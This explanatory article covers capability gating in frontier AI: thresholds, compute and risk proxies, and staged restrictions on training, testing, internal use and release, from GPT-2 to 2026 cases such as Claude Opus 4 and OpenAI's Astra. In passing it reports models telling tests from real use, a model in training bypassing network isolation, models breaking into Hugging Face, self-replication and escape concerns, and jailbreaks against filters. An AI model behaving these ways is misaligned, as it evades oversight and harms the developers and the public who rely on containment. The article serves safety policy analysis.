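# Capability gating in AI: from restricting releases to restricting training and testing

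## What is capability gating, and at which stages of a model's life can it apply?

Capability gating means making a step in the development or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model depend on what the model can do. If tests show that the model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must put specified safeguards in place before taking the next step. The practice concerns the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and other data and can write, program and operate other software. Most of their skills can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that can find flaws in a bank's software could help either the bank or a thief.

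Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models began to publish rules of this kind in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The practice focused on release at first, when people outside the company can start to use a model. In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also began to hold back training runs and in-house use, and much of the current debate is about restrictions at these earlier stages.

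### The parts of a gate

A capability gate is an if-then rule with four parts: an ability, a test for it, a threshold (the level of the ability at which the rule takes effect) and a consequence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule Anthropic once wrote, which lets the company "deploy or store a model" if the model's abilities fall well short of the threshold, or if they exceed it and the required safeguards are in place. The rule blocks deployment or storage only when the model is over the threshold and the safeguards are missing.

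C is a test result, so it seems safest to treat it as a lower bound on what a model can do. One clear success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Testers call the effort to bring out everything a model can do elicitation, and METR found that seven of the twelve policies commit to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

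The consequence may be that development stops. Under Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, the company ends development if a model reaches the critical level and no measure can reduce the risk. More often, the developer may proceed with safeguards, such as filters against dangerous requests or stronger protection for the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone with a copy run it. The developer may also proceed for some users only, for example by limiting access to a model's attack skills to security teams whose identity it has checked. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) considers existing policies thin on this last option and proposes using the same thresholds and tests to decide who may have access to what.

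These policies most often cover help with biological weapons (usually together with chemical ones), cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The last poses a less direct danger, which is that a model doing the work of expert researchers could speed up the arrival of more capable models. Some companies add large-scale persuasion or a model's ability to copy itself across servers. Companies usually define the thresholds in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021.

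OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, proposes using a more general measure, perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure means a better model. A single figure might cover dangers that nobody had thought to list, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned more virology or more law. Two companies can compare their figures only if they score the same text in the same units.

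### Why developers measure capability

Capability gating bases its rules on what a model can do, although people ultimately care about harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three quantities that a rule could use: the computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and the risk of harm it poses. Each is a rough proxy for the next, and computation is the easiest to measure.

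A compute threshold is a limit on the size of the training run, counted in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26. An advantage of this measure is that the developer knows it before the run begins. But better methods let smaller models do dangerous things, as Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), and some very large models may have only harmless abilities. Training compute has also become a worse proxy for dangerous abilities, because more of the recent gains come from later stages of training and from extra computation when the model is used. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that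 deserve a closer look.

A risk threshold directly limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use them. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI company might likewise require that its model not raise the probability of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as ideal in theory. Risk thresholds use the same units for every danger, so a company can be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological threats, whereas two capability thresholds might allow quite different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it is running is acceptable.

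The risk is hard to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tolerates at most 0.01 additional major attacks a year, and that 50 groups a year would try to use its model for one. The company must act once the model raises each group's chance of success by 0.0002. If filters block nine in ten groups, the tolerable increase is 0.002. But nobody knows how many groups would try or how much the model would help each of them, and there is no long record of failures to learn from, as there is for aircraft. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to underestimate the risk.

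Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk they will accept, work out roughly which abilities would push the risk above that level, and then base their decisions mainly on those abilities. This is a sensible compromise, but a capability threshold can be too strict or too lax because it doesn't account for how many people want to do harm or how well society can defend itself.

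### One model, from the first decision to general release

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron. The finished model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks without human help. The company's only capability gate bars it from releasing a model with this ability until it has filters that block requests for attacks. Some real policies are similar. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. For Amazon, Naver and xAI, it listed only conditions for halting deployment.

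Heron starts as a decision to spend money. There is no model yet to use or test, so a gate at this stage has to rest on the previous model's abilities, a forecast or the planned amount of computation. Heron's company faces no condition at this stage, but Anthropic has set one for itself. It has put off the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January at the earliest, as Global News reported in *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, and will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. This condition applies to the safeguards and doesn't involve testing the model.

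Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The engineers running the job have access to the model, which can itself access very little because it produces predictions and takes no actions. Heron learns a good deal about software and its weaknesses at this stage, unless the company has filtered such material out of the data. The engineers save copies of the weights during training, and these are already worth stealing, but a rule about release does not require anyone to guard them.

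Heron begins to act in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It practises programming by running programs on the company's machines. Researchers have access to the model at this stage, and sometimes outsiders do too. For example, staff of the research company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, under agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. What the model can reach depends on how well the machines are isolated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes isolated environments with no live internet access, and a safety review before a model may advance to the next stage. OpenAI has also restricted the training itself. In August 2026 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned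 run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Heron acquires most of its skill at attack during this stage, but its company's one rule does not cover how well the practice machines are isolated.

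The dangerous-capability evaluations come next. In practice they begin before training ends, because developers alternate between training and testing. The testers, who may be employees or outside specialists, want to see the worst that Heron can do, so they have it attack practice targets and give it tools and plenty of computing time. This makes the test itself hazardous, because a model like Heron would find any hole in the practice network. Under a release-only rule, the test result determines whether customers may have the model, but the test itself needs no safeguards.

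Internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work, often begins well before release. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's employees can let a model use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Heron might spend months in internal deployment, reading confidential code and helping to write the software that will train its successor. The company would not have released Heron yet, so its gate would not apply. Outsiders would probably not know, since they learn little about models that companies use only in-house. Anthropic has adopted a restriction for this stage, a 14-day wait before it uses any new advanced model to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait would be the same for Heron as for a model with modest abilities.

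The gate on Heron first applies at limited release, when the company offers the model to selected customers. They use it through the company's servers, and it can access whatever they connect to it. The company could choose to serve only people who defend computer networks. It should define "release" carefully, because outside evaluators may already have had access to the unreleased model, and a loosely written rule leaves it unclear whether that access counts as a release. At general release, anyone can use Heron. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can still filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights for download, it can never recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

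The filters work as the rule intended when customers use Heron, but they don't restrict a thief who copied the weights during training or keep Heron off the internet during a badly isolated test. How much this matters depends on the level of the ability. Before release, only a few hundred or a few thousand known people can use a model, which rules out most ordinary misuse, so for moderate abilities a gate on release may catch most of the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reflects this reasoning. At the High level, the company may not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

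### Ability and obedience

A capability gate restricts Heron because the model can break into defended systems, even if it has never done so without permission. A gate on behaviour would instead respond to disobedience, such as leaving the practice network after being told to stay inside.

News reports easily confuse pauses prompted by a model's conduct with pauses prompted by its capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of August 2026, distinguishes the two. It bases its caution on an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and, "separately", on preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber ability. In September, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training bypassed its network isolation and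 gained limited internet access, according to IT之家. The model's conduct was enough to trigger this halt, regardless of how it might have scored on a threshold test.

One reason to hold back even an obedient model is that it may obey the wrong person. If Heron is perfectly obedient, it will obey whoever steals it, and refusals that the company trained into it may not survive further training by the thief. OpenAI also suggests that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI asserts this possibility more than it argues for it, but anyone who accepts it has grounds to limit a model's capability however the model behaves.

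A model below every threshold can still delete files or deceive its users, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports the objection that a capability threshold does not by itself stop a model from going rogue. But obedience is harder to establish than ability. One break-in to a test system is enough to show that Heron can do it, whereas even after 1,000 independent trials without a violation, its violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule (an upper limit of about 3/n after n trials without a failure, at 95% confidence). At 100,000 tasks a day, that would be 300 violations. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in trials as it does at work, which is doubtful if it can tell the two apart.

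Developers can combine the two kinds of condition. Under OpenAI's November proposal, a measure of capability would determine when a developer has to stop and show its safeguards. The criteria for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour to those monitoring it. Monitorability depends on how visible misconduct is rather than how rare it is, so a Heron that wrote "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning and then cheated would score better than one that cheated without mentioning it.

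## How did developers come to restrict releases by capability?

Developers held models back before any of them had written down a capability threshold. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs, and on familiar subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI published only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and said it was not sure this was the right decision.

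### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and watched what happened after each. According to its six-month follow-up, OpenAI released the version with 124 million weights in February, the 355 million version in May and the 774 million version in August. Synced (2019) reported that the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, followed on 5 November.

For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how much demand there was for good uses, what misuse it had seen and how soon others would build something similar. It set no threshold for any of these factors and no rule for when the next release would come, so an outsider couldn't have predicted the date or shown that OpenAI had released a version too early by its own standards.

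Research partners studied GPT-2 between releases. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI still published the full weights after nine months, and its post on the final release said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

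OpenAI gave the small difference in credibility between the two largest versions of GPT-2 as a reason for releasing the largest. But each step looks harmless when the new model is compared with one that is already public. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May, a difference OpenAI called significant. The lack of observed misuse is also hard to interpret. GPT-2 may have been fairly harmless, the delay may have helped people prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

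AI researchers disagreed about whether the delay was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, called it a stunt. According to VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip company Nvidia, argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with few resources, while malicious groups could rebuild it from what OpenAI had published.

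She was right that others could rebuild GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. But nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size, and some groups that could build one had deliberately copied OpenAI's staged approach, which is partly why the delay lasted as long as it did.

Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, thought that OpenAI was guarding against the wrong kind of danger. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. In his view, society has to restrict access to the most dangerous destructive technologies, but deceptive ones lose much of their force once everyone knows about them. He expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text, as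 they had of photographs after Photoshop. An opposing essay in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Later policies largely match Zhang's distinction, though he may not have influenced them. They concentrate on biological weapons and cyberattacks, where public awareness offers little protection, and give much less attention to persuasion, which is close to what OpenAI feared in 2019.

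### Access without the weights

With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights on its own servers and let approved customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a customer's software sends text and receives the model's reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily.

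The last reason addresses a weakness of the staged release, in which OpenAI could not take back any GPT-2 weights it had published. With GPT-3, it could withdraw a customer's access. It also reviewed each proposed application before it went live, asking who the end users would be and how freely they could generate text. These measures restricted particular uses, but OpenAI still had not stated a level of ability at which it would refuse to offer a model at all. The arrangement also suited the company commercially, so we can learn little from it about what OpenAI would have done if caution had cost it money.

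An API protects against misuse only while nobody else has the weights. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer that wants to control access after release therefore needs to secure the weights beforehand, which is one way release policies come to involve earlier stages of development.

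### Separate decisions about training and deployment

By early 2023 some developers were having their models tested for abilities far more dangerous than writing fake news. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, a team called ARC Evals (later METR) tested whether the models could acquire resources and spread copies of themselves. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) described how a company could use such results. Its 21 authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

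"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) called for evaluations of both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. For the first kind, it proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. This assumption lets a company set a threshold based on capabilities alone.

Shevlane and colleagues then separated decisions about training from decisions about deployment. The first line of defence, they wrote, is to avoid training a model that combines dangerous abilities with bad inclinations. Before a large run, the developer should test weaker models and try to forecast the results, and during the run it should test at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, it should delay a planned run or pause one in progress. It could then investigate the cause, change the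 data or the training method, or train a smaller model. They also advised companies that might have to pause to have other work ready for the idle chips and not to promise customers or investors a model by a certain date.

For deployment, the developer would decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, and would widen access gradually as evidence accumulated. Shevlane and colleagues also saw risks before release. They wrote that a model might need testing before a company's own researchers used it as a coding assistant, because it could insert subtle flaws into the code. They also recommended isolating risky models, tightly controlling their network access and defending their weights against outsiders, insiders and the models themselves.

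The main ideas behind restrictions on training and internal use were in print by May 2023, in a paper with authors at three leading developers. The paper did not specify how much ability would be too much, or whether test results should inform decisions or bind them. It also warned that its own advice carried a risk, because a developer that keeps adjusting its methods until a model passes the tests may select models that only appear safe.

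### The first written thresholds

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, Anthropic published the first policy with binding levels in September 2023, and ARC Evals helped write it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2.

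A model could reach ASL-3 in either of two ways. One was to substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, compared with the risk when people had only search engines and textbooks. The other was to succeed at half of a set of tasks designed to detect early signs of autonomous replication. An ability also counted if further work costing less than 1% of the training budget could bring it out. Anthropic would not measure the added risk against other companies' models, because a competitor's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable.

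Anthropic set two groups of requirements for ASL-3 models, one for deployment and one for training. It would not deploy such a model until it had strong protections against misuse, including controls on its own staff's use, and until thorough expert testing had found no risk of catastrophe. It would not train such a model, or continue training one that tests showed had reached ASL-3, until its security was strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could not steal them without significant expense.

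The second set addresses theft of the weights and escape during internal use, which are risks even if the company never releases the model. Anthropic would pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the precautions in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Release and training thus had the same threshold but different conditions.

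OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), Axios quoted the company's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, as saying, "We really need to have science." The framework covered four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would score each as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards, and the highest score would determine the model's overall level.

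OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set a stricter limit for release than for training. The company could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, but it could further develop any model that scored high or below. It could therefore keep improving a model that it was not allowed to release, though it promised stronger security against theft for models at the high level.

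Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* summarises the definitions of the two levels for cybersecurity. A model rated high could find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carry out an attack if given a detailed strategy. A model rated critical could develop attacks of the highest grade by itself, or devise and execute new ones from a general goal.

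Both limits applied to a model's risk score after safeguards. OpenAI could continue training a model whose raw ability was critical if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to high. In that case, the company also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin a critical-risk task unless someone explicitly told it to. OpenAI could release a model whose raw ability was high if safeguards reduced the risk to medium, and it mentioned restricting access to trusted parties as one possible safeguard.

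### Other companies adopt thresholds

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more had joined by the following March, according to METR. The signatories agreed to publish how they would assess severe risks and to define thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, with each company choosing its own. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

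Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the same month. The framework defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risk unless the company took precautions. The company planned tests to give warning before a model reached those levels. If a model reached the warning level before the precautions were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Allowing other steps made the commitment to pause less definite, but the framework called for a response before a model had the dangerous ability.

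Meta's framework of February 2025, like OpenAI's, set a higher limit for development than for release. Meta would not release a model at its high level, which could bring someone significantly closer to carrying out a catastrophic attack, until safeguards had reduced the risk. Its rule on ending development applied at the critical level, to models that would "uniquely enable" such an attack.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced the earlier four levels with two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented ones. High models require safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also require them during development.

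OpenAI defined both levels separately for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a High model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. In self-improvement, a High model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant would, and a Critical model can fully automate AI research.

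| Policy | Rule for release | Rule for development | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Misuse protections in place, and expert testing finds no risk of catastrophe | Stronger security for the weights first; otherwise training pauses | ASL-3 for both |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Only if the score after safeguards is medium or below | Only if the score after safeguards is high or below | High for release; critical for development |
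| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Hold until precautions are ready, or take other steps | Hold until precautions are ready, or take other steps | A warning level below a Critical Capability Level, for both |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No deployment if the risk can't be kept below the threshold | No development if the risk can't be kept below the threshold | Thresholds set by each company |
| Meta, February 2025 | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Development stops if safeguards can't reduce the risk | High for release; critical for development |
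| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sufficient safeguards before deployment | Sufficient safeguards during development too | High for release; Critical for development |

Restrictions on training are thus as old as written restrictions on release. In Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, both began at the same capability level. OpenAI and Meta set a higher level for restricting development, so they could continue to improve some models that were too dangerous to release.

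### Whether the limits on training came too late

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed OpenAI's first framework but objected strongly to its limit on development. He argued that a company that stops training only when a model reaches the critical level has already built a critical-risk model. Someone could steal it, or it could do damage during training. He wanted OpenAI to stop when further training might plausibly take a model to the critical level, without counting safeguards, and to lower several of the critical thresholds.

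His best example comes from the thresholds for autonomy. A model could score critical by being able to copy itself out of the company under the security of the time, which OpenAI itself was relying on. A test that detected this ability would therefore show that the model might already have been able to leave, perhaps for as long as the test had been running. The example for persuasion is similar, because employees have to read a model's output to find out that it can persuade almost anyone of anything.

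The objection is weaker for biological weapons. A model that explains how to make one does no harm until somebody acts on the explanation, and Mowshowitz was less worried about OpenAI's employees having access to that knowledge. A developer could reasonably continue training a model with biological abilities it would not release to the public, as long as it protected the weights.

Mowshowitz also thought that the high and critical levels were too close together. In biology, for example, a high-level model would enable an undergraduate with one introductory course to create a known threat, while a critical one would enable anyone to do it. He doubted that this difference mattered much, since a capable model could teach many people the introductory course. If two levels are that close, a model may pass quickly from the one that blocks release to the one that blocks training, leaving the company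 little time to prepare. He based his view on the definitions, as no model had yet reached either level.

OpenAI's wording partly addressed the objection. The company promised to have safeguards ready by the time a model reached the critical level, and the rule covered models that OpenAI forecast would reach it, so the policy as written required action beforehand. Mowshowitz approved of the reference to forecasts, but he did not trust safeguards applied to a critical-level model during further training, because nobody knew whether the training process itself was safe. The disagreement is about whether a developer can forecast that a model will reach the critical level and whether it can contain a model that has.

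The developers had reasons for not stopping sooner. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it aimed to make the use of more capable models safe, not to prohibit their development, and that such models might also help prevent catastrophes. When it announced the policy, the company described the levels as balancing the targeting of catastrophic risk with the encouragement of beneficial uses and progress on safety. It also found it hard to write detailed requirements for models that did not exist. It left ASL-4 undefined in 2023 but promised to define the tests for that level before training an ASL-3 model.

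OpenAI argued that safety research depends on experience with capable models. It wanted to learn from real-world use. In the 2023 framework, it wrote that for safety work to keep pace, "we cannot simply do less". In 2025 it added that the abilities it tracked would also produce some of AI's greatest expected benefits in science and engineering.

Few people have access to a model before release, which may be a better argument for putting the stricter limit on release. But this is a weak reason for a late limit on development when a model can escape or attack systems on its own, since it needs no users to cause harm. The developers' reasons support separate limits for some dangers, but they don't show that OpenAI set the critical level for autonomy correctly.

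In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI kept Critical as the level at which safeguards become necessary during development, rather than adopting Mowshowitz's proposal to stop earlier. It also applied the levels to fewer dangers, tracking one only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled under its rules for model behaviour and its policies on political use. Autonomous replication and a model's ability to undermine safeguards became subjects for further research. In 2023, the ability to survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instructions was enough for a model to score Critical, but under the revised framework this ability no longer triggered the rule on development by itself.

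## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

The first models approached the written thresholds in the spring of 2025. Over the next eighteen months, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted several releases because of what a model could do, or might be able to do. In the three earliest cases, the developer acted without having established that the model had the dangerous ability.

| Model | Ability of concern | What the developer concluded | Restriction on release | Duration |
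|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Help with biological and similar weapons | Could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections | Filters for everyone, exemptions for vetted users | No end date |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Help with biological weapons | High, as a precaution | Safeguards in place at launch | No end date |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Cyberattacks | High, as a precaution | Safeguards in place at launch | No end date |
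| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Cyberattacks | Too dangerous for general release | Selected defenders only | About four months, February to June |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Cyberattacks | Critical not ruled out on 7 August, confirmed on 1 September | Restricted rollout from 3 September, with the most advanced attack skills for testers only | 27 days from first warning to rollout; no end date for the limit on attack skills |
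| Newer Anthropic models (announced November 2026) | Misuse | Filters not good enough for more capable models | No general release | Until the filters improve |

### The evidence behind each restriction

As of May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model was far enough below this threshold not to need the stronger ASL-3 protections, but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare those protections for its next top model, Claude Opus 4, before it knew whether that model would need them.

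Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the main tests, a trial with human participants. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, an online primer on the model, reports scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times the control score. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8 times, and the company judged the result too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

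The multiplier is very uncertain because the groups were so small. At the ends of the stated margins, it could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%), so it is hard to tell from the trial whether the model was above or below the limit.

The other evidence was mixed. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. But according to Anthropic's assessment, quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, the model also made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". It also could not reliably carry out automated tasks in computational biology.

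OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for its user, as High for biology. It had announced preparations in June, as its models approached that level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

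In cybersecurity, OpenAI anticipated the High level from its models' rising scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that these scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company then began to plan as though every new model might reach High. In February 2026 it gave that rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, again as a precaution. The scores show how fast the models were improving, but they don't prove that a model can attack a well-defended system, because practice systems are built to have a solution.

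Anthropic had stronger concerns about its Mythos-class models, the first of which it had in February 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to Anthropic, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because it considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous. The ASL-3 threshold behind its concerns about Opus 4 covers weapons of mass destruction, not this skill. Withholding Mythos therefore looks more like a judgement about one model than the application of a numbered level.

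On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model to approach that level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said less than two weeks later that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which defines the Critical level, because the document no longer suited the systems it was building.

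OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier model, and used much less text to do it. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

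Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that had extra protection against attack. It built a chain of exploits that, when the browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, because a working attack on defended software proves that the model can make one. It still falls a little short of the threshold's requirement for attacks on "many" critical systems, because the post describes only one browser and one operating system in any detail. OpenAI may well have had more evidence than it published. It has not said how many systems count as "many", so outsiders cannot check the rating against the definition.

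### Filters, vetted users and delay

In most of these cases the developer still released the model but restricted what people could do with it. The mildest restriction gives everyone access but blocks certain requests and answers. For Opus 4, Anthropic used Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read all of Claude's inputs and outputs. To build them, Anthropic sorted uses of Claude into those it prohibits, those it might permit despite their relevance to weapons, and clearly harmless ones. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers to block the prohibited ones. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

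The filters are not meant to hide every dangerous fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, which anyone can look up. Making and using a weapon takes many difficult steps over a long time, and the experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would contribute most by helping repeatedly along the way. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that reliably get past the protections on a whole subject. It pays outsiders to report them, runs slower, more accurate checks on past conversations, and trains the filters on many variations of each new jailbreak it discovers.

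Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks during this work, and Anthropic says it has fixed them. The filters make misuse harder but cannot fully prevent it, and they sometimes block legitimate requests. ASL-3 also requires better protection of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

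OpenAI relies more heavily on the model's own refusals. When testers used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters may catch some of the requests that Astra accepts. But an attacker can try many times, so even an 8.5% acceptance rate would be high if refusals were the only protection. OpenAI applies a stricter standard to accounts it considers risky, and it warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

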